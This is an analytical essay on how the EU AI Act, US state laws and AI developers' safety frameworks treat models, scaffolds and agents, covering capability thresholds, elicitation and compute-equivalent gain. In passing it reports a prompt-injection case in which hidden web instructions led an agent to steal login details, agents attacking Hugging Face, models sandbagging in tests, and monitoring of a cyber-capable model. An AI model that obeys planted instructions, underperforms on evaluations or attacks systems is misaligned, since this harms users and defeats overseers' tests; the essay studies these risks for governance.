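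The standard is set by the most advanced models, so it rises as they improve. The Commission can also adjust the 10^25 figure and add other indicators to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. By contrast, the proposed American FRONTIER Act would let its regulator only raise the thresholds.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's "level of autonomy" and "the tools it has access to". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, such factors can be decisive.

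A model's weights can't use tools until someone builds a scaffold around them, so this criterion brings part of the system into a decision about the model. It also partly addresses Sara Hooker's objection that small models keep catching up with large ones. If a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could, given a terminal, break into computers as well as the leading models, the Commission could designate it without changing the general threshold.

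But designation depends on someone noticing the model, and the provider's extra duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The Commission must also name a particular model. This is straightforward if one network provides nearly all of the ability and the tools are standard, but if the ability comes from many models working together, there may be no single model whose capabilities justify designation.

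Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission alone enforces these rules, and its powers to do so, including fines, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

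### Who becomes the provider of a changed model

The duties attached to a model still apply when it becomes part of a system. If a company puts its own model into its own chatbot, it has the duties for both the model and the system. If a second company builds the chatbot, the first company is still the model's provider.

The European Commission also considers a developer that sells a model only outside the EU. If another company builds a system on that model and brings the system to Europe, the developer still counts as the model's provider, unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU. If it has excluded such use, the company that built the system becomes the model's provider. This is unusual because the system builder takes on model duties even though it may never have changed the weights.

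Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with its large initial training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as work on the same model. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess it continuously, so whether an update counts as a substantial modification matters less than it does under the American state laws. The Commission admits that it chose this broad notion of a model partly because techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to say where one model ends.

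When a different company modifies the model, the Commission asks whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If it does, the company becomes the provider of the modified model. As an indication, the guidelines use computation:

training compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to take more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more computation.

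A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model beyond the threshold need only document its changes and the data it used for them. If the original model is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the company takes on the full duties, starting with notifying the Commission.

The Commission concedes that few modifications come near a third of the original computation, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Light fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would fall far short of that figure, though it might well increase the risk. Because the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that such a change was significant, but a company reading the guidelines would have little reason to expect this.

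Writing a scaffold involves no training, so under this criterion it doesn't make anyone the provider of a model. That is slightly at odds with the Commission's reasoning. The Commission makes the modifier responsible partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. The same may be true of an elaborate scaffold that a customer writes a year after the model's release.

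The Act uses different criteria to transfer duties for systems. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. As amended by the Omnibus, the article then requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system should not be adapted in this way. A firm that turned the repair agent into a credit assessor would therefore take on a provider's duties without training anything. A firm that gave the agent better software for breaking into computers would not take on high-risk duties, because no listed use covers that, nor would it become the model's provider.

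The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models date from 18 July 2025, and there is no sign that it has revised them. Mayer Brown dates guidelines on the subject to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same criterion as the 2025 text.

### What the Code of Practice requires developers to test

The Act requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art" but does not describe them. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

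The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a provider must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also look for other systemic risks that the model's capabilities might create.

The code requires tests that bring out what the model can do in practice, including when it is part of a larger system with tools or a scaffold. The tests should be open-ended enough to reveal unexpected abilities. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of observing a model in an agent that pursues a goal through a long series of actions, rather than only checking its answers to separate requests. Short tests with a plain prompt, which the American state laws seem to allow, would probably not satisfy the code if customers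 were running the model in agents for hours.

The EU combines a model-based trigger with an assessment that covers at least some systems, and it places the duty on the model's provider. When the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, the code requires a safety margin for uncertainty, the limits of its tests and later improvements in capability. The margin matters for scaffolds because outsiders may build better ones after testing ends. If the risk is unacceptable, or likely to become so, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back. The code also gives a role to independent evaluators and requires the provider to monitor the model after release.

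It is much less clear how many systems a provider has to imagine. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026), Gardhouse and Oueslati ask what the duty to consider "foreseeable" integration into agents requires. Any developer can foresee that customers will give its model a terminal, but it is harder to foresee that one of them will combine it with two competitors' models and a specialised debugger. No developer could test every such combination. Gardhouse and Oueslati also point out that the code acknowledges risks that arise only from interactions between agents, where no single output is harmful. The code doesn't explain how to reduce those risks or whether the model's provider is responsible for them.

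In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Verification seems especially necessary for scaffolds, because a weak scaffold can produce a reassuring test result without anyone falsifying anything.

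### When several parts count as one system

A vendor might sell a hiring product made of three programs. The first extracts the qualifications from each application, the second scores them against the job, and the third sorts the scores into a list for a manager. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas if they only perform a preparatory task. The vendor could claim that the first program merely prepares data and the third sorts numbers, which would leave only the scoring program to assess.

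The draft guidelines of May 2026 appear to prevent this through joint assessment. Parts whose joint output materially influences a decision count as one system unless they are genuinely separable. Under this test, the three hiring programs would be a single high-risk system because the manager relies on the list they produce together.

As Mayer Brown summarises the draft, a system that directs a person to relevant data can be preparatory, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role and is not exempt. Under the draft, a ranking tool is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, while a tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is not. The advert checker would probably count as separable even if the vendor packaged it with the ranking tool, since the ranking doesn't depend on it.

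This test depends on what the assembled system does, regardless of who made each part or how much computation went into it. It works for hiring and lending because the provider has specified what the product is for, so an assessor knows which decision to examine and can trace the parts that contribute to it.

Classifying systems by intended purpose does little to prevent catastrophic misuse. Someone who assembles an AI system to attack a power grid is unlikely to publish an intended purpose or submit the system for assessment. The possibility of misuse also does not make an ordinary product high-risk, because the Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. A provider must consider such misuse only if its system is high-risk for another reason. The hiring vendor must therefore consider how people could abuse its product, but the firm selling the repair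 agent need not, even though the repair agent would be more useful to a burglar.

The idea of a decision also fits agents badly, because an agent that breaks into a hospital's network does harm directly, rather than by influencing what someone decides about a person, as a credit score does at a bank. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, subject to conditions, but any new entry would still apply only if a provider intended that use.

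### Whether the existing definitions are enough for agents

The European Commission says the Act doesn't need a separate category for agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary" and has not ruled out further measures. It has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

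Nannini and colleagues regard the EU AI Act's lack of a definition of "agent" as deliberate, and they give a good reason for it, which is that the law can keep working as designs change. Most agents share a similar structure, and their legal treatment depends on where they operate, what actions they take and whose rights they affect. A statutory definition would probably also lead companies to argue that their products fell just outside it.

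But they also found that as of early 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's transparency guidelines of July 2026 have since addressed a narrow point, requiring an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. In November, according to Uuk, a forum that advises the Commission discussed agents as a possible subject for its future work.

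Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, but criticise what it requires and from whom. They argue that only model providers must address the risks of misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. This slightly understates the duties of providers of high-risk agents, who must also consider foreseeable misuse, as Gardhouse and Oueslati's longer paper with Kolt acknowledges. If anything, it overstates the duties of providers whose agents aren't high-risk, such as the repair agent, because the cybersecurity duties they mention apply only to high-risk systems.

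There is a case for placing most of the burden on model providers. They decide when to release a capability and who can have it, and training a model once to refuse a dangerous request is more reliable than leaving every downstream firm to block it. Gardhouse and colleagues make this case, but add that providers have little control over how customers build the model into an agent once they have access. Many safeguards are also designed to detect a single harmful request, and work poorly when an agent reaches a harmful result through a long series of steps that each seem harmless.

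One of their examples shows why the system's builder matters. Attackers hid instructions in a web page, and Google's Antigravity agent followed them and stole a user's login details and code. Better training might make a model less likely to obey such instructions. But whoever designs the scaffold decides whether the software that reads untrusted web pages can also read passwords, and that is often not the model's provider.

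The deployer makes similar choices. The bank can decide whether its repair agent may write to live servers or only to a copy. That choice could affect the damage from a mistake more than any change to the weights. Yet the Act gives deployers light duties, even for high-risk systems. They must mainly follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this worrying because the deployer may be best able to control an agent in use.

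They draw two broader criticisms from such cases. The first is that the Act is too centred on artefacts, because it attaches rules to a particular model or system and assumes that this has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk once it is in use. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. After early failures, an improved version with a second agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The artefact had not changed, but its new customers were very good at persuading it to do things.

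That is a fair illustration, though it may be more a criticism of the tests than of the idea of testing a system. A tester could have included manipulative customers. The Act also doesn't rely entirely on a single inspection before release, because providers of high-risk systems and of systemic-risk models must keep reassessing their risks. The criticism is stronger for risks that those duties don't cover. Providers of high-risk systems need only manage risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information, which excludes much of what happens when an agent interacts with unexpected people and other software.

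The other criticism is that responsibility is divided among many companies. The Act tries to connect them through disclosure, by requiring a model provider to give the companies that build on its model a good understanding of what it can and can't do. Gardhouse and colleagues think a provider could comply by giving a few general caveats, and that a downstream company has few ways to demand more. Even a complete account might not be enough, because the provider can't describe risks that appear only with another company's tools and settings. This seems the more serious of the two problems, because redefining the artefact as the whole system could still leave no single company that knew how all of it worked.

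The Act is strict towards some agents and lenient towards others. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. If they are right, some agents for hiring or lending will be unlawful once those requirements apply, while few system-level requirements will apply to a far more capable hacking agent.

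The duties on models give the Commission some oversight of agents in practice. In autumn 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk. The best-known of these incidents was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had trained the model and was also running the agents, so the Commission could ask the same provider about both. If a customer had built and run the agents, OpenAI could have explained how it tested the model but might have known little about the scaffold, and the Act's model rules would not have required the customer to explain it.

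## Capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

The American state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework but mostly let them choose what to test and how much effort to put into testing, so much depends on what the companies have written. The best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Each company adopted its first version voluntarily, before any of those laws passed. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document on how it meets its legal duties but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

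The frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A developer can calculate training compute with a formula, but it has to run tests to find out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer then labels the model as above or below the threshold, though the evidence always comes from a system that the testers built.

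OpenAI sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. At the "High" level, AI makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. (Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.) At the "Critical" level, AI creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

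Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now commits to less than it did before. For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following unilaterally. The recommendations are mostly that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, whereas earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls.

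### What the thresholds name

The thresholds themselves name several different things.

| Threshold | What must have the ability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | "The model" |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | "The model", which in one variant someone can connect to "tools and equipment" |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, High | "The model" |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | "A tool-augmented model", or simply "model" |
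| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | "AI systems" |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | "AI systems", which a team would use through "the model" |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "AI systems that are highly relied on" |
| Anthropic: automated research | "AI systems", and then "our models" |

Developers use "system" and "model" loosely in their safety frameworks, so the choice of word shouldn't be given too much weight. OpenAI uses both "covered system" and "covered model" when describing the same procedure, and Anthropic defines its thresholds in terms of systems but writes its regular risk reports about models. A more important difference is that some thresholds depend on facts that can't be learned by examining a model's weights.

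Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how the AI is used. It covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. The same model could meet this description inside Anthropic, where it might influence how the company trains and tests its successors, but not at a bank's help desk. Anthropic accordingly labels the column listing its thresholds "capability or usage threshold".

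The thresholds for automated research partly measure the company rather than its models. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A system that could do the work at fifty times the cost would not count, so the threshold depends partly on the price of inference compute. The threshold would also be met if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Testing a model could not show whether this had happened. In Anthropic's example, progress equivalent to a ninefold scale-up each year would become an 81-fold one, because two years of progress would fit into one.

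Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Goemans and colleagues (nine of the eleven authors work at the company) write that its framework and the other two concentrate on risks that a developer can assess and reduce before releasing a model. They also write that performance depends strongly on finding the best scaffold, and that the developer may not find it in time.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

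OpenAI's High threshold for biology shows how a determination works, because OpenAI describes the tests for it in some detail.

The threshold starts from a threat scenario in which someone with only basic technical training wants to make a known kind of biological weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it gives such people "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that enables them to succeed and that they could not have got from the tools available in 2021.

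Having a novice make the weapon would be irresponsible, so testers use substitute tasks. These cover five stages: developing the initial idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. Some tasks test knowledge, such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. Others test whether the AI can act through tools, for example by ordering materials over the internet. Most of the routine tests are automated, and OpenAI sets in advance the score that would suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. It can follow these tests with slower work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

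*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. OpenAI aims to match what the attacker in the scenario could extract, so its testers use the most capable settings, the "best presently-available scaffolds" and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could. The tested system therefore differs from the product. It is more dangerous in one respect, because it almost never refuses, but a customer may later make the product more capable than the tested system by writing a better scaffold.

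OpenAI allows for ability that its tests missed by treating each result as a lower bound and taking the uncertainty into account, but it gives no figure for the margin. Anthropic's first policy did give one. It required a sixfold "buffer", so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise number. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Even a precise buffer would have suited scaffolds poorly, because it measured distance in scaling, and there is no particular reason to expect a clever scaffold to add less ability than a sixfold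 scale-up.

OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by judgement. Its staff compile the test scores in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can ask for deeper tests. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

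If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must protect the weights against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model externally. A second report lists the ways harm could occur in the planned deployment and describes how well each safeguard works. This report covers a particular product with its own users, filters and tools, whereas the capability tests measure what someone could do with the model.

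*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. Readers can't tell from the framework how many attempts a model gets or how much inference compute the testers use. Anthropic's framework is even vaguer. The company must document its tests and their results for each model that a risk report covers, and it promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but it doesn't specify a scaffold, tools or running time. Anthropic defends flexibility because specific methods go out of date. That is true, but it is also harder for outsiders to hold the company to a flexible standard.

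### Under-elicitation

When testers fail to bring out an ability that the model would show in a better system, the result is *under-elicitation*. It can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 2 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will almost always see it fail. If the attempts are independent and it is easy to check whether an attack works, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

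1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 33 per cent in 20 attempts and 98 per cent in 200. A tester who allowed one attempt would probably report that the model couldn't do the task, even though the same model would be dangerous if an attacker needed only one success and could make 200 attempts.

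Anthropic has admitted to a version of this mistake. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques: "best-of-N", which means taking several attempts and keeping the best, and prompting the model to reason in writing before it answers (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began to track such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it responded by lengthening the interval between assessments from three months to six. The longer interval seems sensible, because a test run on time with a poor scaffold can be worse than no test if people believe the result.

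A model might also hold back in tests, performing differently than it would in real conditions. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it as a subject for research. OpenAI says that if its testers can't overcome the problem, they should use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored otherwise.

Nearly all of these errors understate what a model can do. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a fair test, testers know that at least one system built on it can do so. A failure shows that the system they tested failed, but they learn much less about the systems they didn't build.

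Developers can't build every possible system around a model. Ten optional tools can be combined in 1,024 ways, and adding a choice of five prompting styles and four time limits gives 20,480 systems without any new software. Each would have to attempt many tasks. Most of these systems would perform much alike, so a good engineer can skip nearly all of them, but the important scaffold may be one that nobody has thought of yet. Goemans and colleagues point out that writing a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, that many people outside the developer can do it, and that the method for building a good one spreads freely. They cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, in autumn 2025.

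Some outsiders also have information that the developer lacks. A government agency could combine a model with classified data or with software flaws it has never disclosed. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities to build tests using such material, though they doubt that the results would generalise. Better models may make the problem worse, because they can use more elaborate scaffolds. The next section covers how much scaffolds add in practice, but even one scaffold that takes a model over a threshold is a problem for the developer, whatever the average effect.

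### What a given attacker could do in a given time

A developer that cannot find a model's maximum ability can turn to the narrower question that Goemans and colleagues describe, of what an actor with given resources could bring out in a given time. In symbols, for a model *M*, resources *R* and time *T*:

ability(*M*, *R*, *T*) = the highest score of any system built on *M* that an actor with *R* could build and run within *T*

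Without the limits on *R* and *T*, this would be the absolute ceiling. The limits let testers leave out systems that the attacker couldn't obtain, and set a budget for the testing itself. If the scenario involves three skilled people with $50,000 and two months, testers should have at least comparable skill, money and time, or good reason to think that less is enough.

Both companies' texts contain parts of this standard. OpenAI's instruction to match "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" is close to it. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a rule that testers use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation with a duty to match the "expected efforts of potential adversaries", but its current policy has no equivalent instruction. The current policy does describe some attackers quite precisely. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it describes a team with millions of dollars and support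 from recent PhDs from leading programmes. The baseline is what such a team could do using only the best AI of 2023.

The standard makes testing more manageable, but the result depends heavily on how the developer sets *R* and *T*. A team that copies a scaffold from the internet needs far fewer resources than the team that invented it, so testers who count the resources needed to invent it will underestimate what attackers with few resources can do. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, the time *T* has no obvious limit. Goemans and colleagues concede that, even with this standard, a developer may be unable to anticipate every capability that people will draw out of its model.

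They propose two ways of dealing with what remains. A developer can keep testing after release, watching public leaderboards and code repositories for new techniques. It can also forecast the gap between its test results and what users will eventually achieve. They think forecasting is most promising for inference compute, where performance tends to follow regular curves, less promising for scaffolds, and least promising for special assets, whose current effect is hard even to measure.

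### When a change calls for new tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for retesting. OpenAI retests in response to events. Its framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report doesn't address. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any agentic system that substantially extends what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. They also include significant changes to an existing model's deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding major features. The proposed FRONTIER Act gives nearly the same three examples of a "substantial modification".

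If OpenAI itself sold the repair agent, adding a terminal could therefore require new tests, even though the weights would not change. But if a customer added the terminal, OpenAI's deployment would not have changed, and the framework would rely on a more general promise to track improvements in elicitation and reassess its tests "as needed". A smaller model distilled from one below the High level would ordinarily need no new tests, unless there was reason to expect a significant gain in capability.

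Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering all the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds. A change of scaffold does not trigger an analysis by itself. An earlier version of the policy came closer to such a trigger. From October 2024, it called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

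One advantage of a fixed schedule over OpenAI's approach is that nobody has to notice that a change was important. A scaffold that outsiders invent in March could therefore be considered by autumn. But the policy doesn't require staff to retest old models with new scaffolds, so whether they consider it is up to them.

### One model as Fable and Mythos

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Anthropic released them with different safeguards, and Mythos is the less restricted. The weights and the ability to help with a weapon or an attack, if someone builds the right system, belong to the model, while the filters and the choice of who may use Mythos belong to the deployed system.

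Read literally, Anthropic's thresholds don't make this division. They refer to "AI systems with the ability to" give dangerous help, and Mythos, as its customers use it, might have an ability that Fable lacks because of its filters. But Anthropic treats filters as mitigations, and the safeguards it lists for the lowest weapons threshold include both filters and exemptions from them for trusted users. One would therefore expect a single finding about a single model to lead to two products with different filters.

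The policy separates models from systems most clearly where it discusses how harm could occur. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should argue both that people won't cause catastrophic harm through its products and that they won't do so by stealing the weights. The distinction between Fable and Mythos matters a great deal to the first argument but is irrelevant to the second, because a thief who copied the weights could omit the filters and add their own scaffold.

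A tester therefore needs to examine different configurations for different purposes. To learn what the model can do, it makes sense to test the least restricted configuration with a strong scaffold. To learn whether the public can get dangerous help from Fable, the tester has to try to get past its filters. If the public product gave no dangerous help, that would be poor evidence about what the weights could do without those filters.

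This arrangement leaves a gap in the timetable. If Anthropic gave many more customers access to Mythos 5.1, more people could use its abilities, but the policy's requirement to analyze a new model immediately would not apply, because no model would have become more capable. Anthropic would have to report a noteworthy change in safeguards, but could generally do so in a later risk report.

### Astra at the Critical level

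OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber ability. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access", Astra can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. The company then limited who could use Astra's full cyber abilities.

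The designation is a claim that someone could build a sufficiently dangerous system from the model. Limiting access doesn't make that less true, so OpenAI was right not to lower the label for the public version. The limits change how many people can get such a system to work. OpenAI assumes that the model has tools when it measures capability, but it allows a safeguards report to argue that a model can't cause harm because it lacks access to the necessary channels. This is consistent for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, but the argument fails if someone steals the weights.

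The safeguards OpenAI adopted before release applied to particular combinations of model and setting. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the strictest security rules covered any computing job that involved Astra or other cyber models. From 7 August, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, the monitoring rule covered only reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it monitored, which may explain why it didn't monitor everything.

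To leave a margin for error, OpenAI took these measures without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. By 18 August, many Astra jobs were on hold until they met the new rules, while others continued under them. The published framework offered little guidance. It called for a halt to further development after any Critical finding until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had observed that OpenAI had not yet specified them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document. When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still working on a framework for the structured safety arguments it now wants before frontier reinforcement learning continues.

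OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviewing at each stage whether the combined protections are enough for "the model's capabilities and access". This is a better question than whether the model has crossed a threshold, because it takes the system into account. But OpenAI controls only part of the access. A customer who connects Astra to their own network and tools changes what the model can reach, and OpenAI may see the text that passes through its servers without knowing what the model is connected to.

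## How much a system adds to its model

A test of a model is a good guide to what the systems people build on it can do if those systems do little better than the ones the testers tried. Researchers have measured the difference many times, mostly on puzzles, mathematics and programming. Their results range from no detectable gain to scores several times as high, depending on the task, the model and the baseline.

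### Inference, systems and assets

Goemans and colleagues use "non-model gain" for any improvement in ability that doesn't come from a model's main training run or the standard training that follows it. They divide these gains into three kinds.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when the model runs. One example is Qwen3-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters. With a technique called recursive self-aggregation, in which a model repeatedly combines several of its own attempts into better ones, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Extra computation helped older models much less. It became more useful once developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length.

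*Systems gain* comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep is the standard example. Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly in this group because it changes the model itself.

*Asset gain* comes from something the developer and its testers don't have. For example, a government might run a model inside a secret range for practising cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues give no measured case, since holders of such assets rarely publish what they do with them.

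A real product usually combines these. An agent that looks for software flaws needs a scaffold that helps it recognise them and a lot of inference compute to search many programs and try many attacks. Goemans and colleagues also expect gains from robot bodies, from models that keep learning after release, and from large numbers of AI systems interacting, but these are mostly still to come.

### Compute-equivalent gain

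Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a general-knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for them. Suppose a model trained with *C* operations gets a better score once someone adds a scaffold. Let *C′* be the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that better score without the scaffold. Then

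compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the scaffold did as much for the score as training with five times the computation.

One example uses Google's PaLM models. Google trained both the 62-billion-parameter and the 540-billion-parameter versions on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute differs by the same factor as their size, about 9 (540/62). On a set of school mathematics problems, prompting the smaller model to reason step by step raised its score more than switching to the larger model did. The compute-equivalent gain was therefore at least about 9. The prompt required no training, but each answer took up to ten times as much computation to produce.

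Where no two models allow such a direct comparison, the estimate needs an assumption about how scores rise with compute. In another case, using 200 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score from 52 to 72 per cent. A better way of training the *verifier*, a second model that rates candidate solutions, raised it by 8 points. If multiplying compute by the same factor adds the same number of points each time, the better verifier training had the same effect as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

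Davidson and colleagues used published results on what are now old models and ran no experiments of their own. They found that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

The gain varies enormously by task. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, had a gain above 20 on tests of facts and arithmetic but essentially none on translation. Some of this variation is unsurprising, since a calculator only helps with arithmetic. But the gain also depends on how much extra training would have helped, which can make it misleading. If a hundredfold increase in training compute hardly changes the score on a test, even a modest improvement from a scaffold translates into a huge gain. For one combination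 of fine-tuning and majority voting, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 6 on an easy mathematics test and 1.2 million on a hard one. They say some of these figures look implausibly high. If no bare model can do a task at all, such as running a chemistry experiment through a robot, *C′* doesn't exist and the gain is undefined.

They also suspect that gains from several techniques don't multiply. In one experiment on a programming model, the researchers added six intended improvements one after another, and the share of problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent. Three of the six slightly lowered the score.

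Compute-equivalent gain would be hard to use in legal thresholds because it varies by task. The American and European thresholds already count training compute, so a regulator could multiply a model's training compute by the gain from its scaffold and compare the result with 10^26. Suppose the model from the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, has a scaffold with a gain of 9 on arithmetic and 1 on translation. The adjusted total is 3.2 × 10^26 for arithmetic and 3.6 × 10^25 for translation, so the same system is both above and below the threshold. The adjusted total would also include estimated operations that nobody performed, whereas the legal count includes only those a developer performed. And nobody can calculate the gain before training if the scaffold doesn't exist yet.

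Goemans and colleagues suggest that asset gain could be large, citing Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can be worth a thousandfold increase in training compute. That figure also needs to be treated with care. It probably comes from a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, whose estimated gain was 1,700 on hard mathematics but only about 5 on the easier tests. The 1,700 estimate relies on the same assumption about scaling that produced the 1.2 million.

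### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark published results for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and scores well by needing few moves compared with people. The Standard harness is deliberately minimal and identical for every company's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses the history when it grows too long.

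The figures, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, include the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
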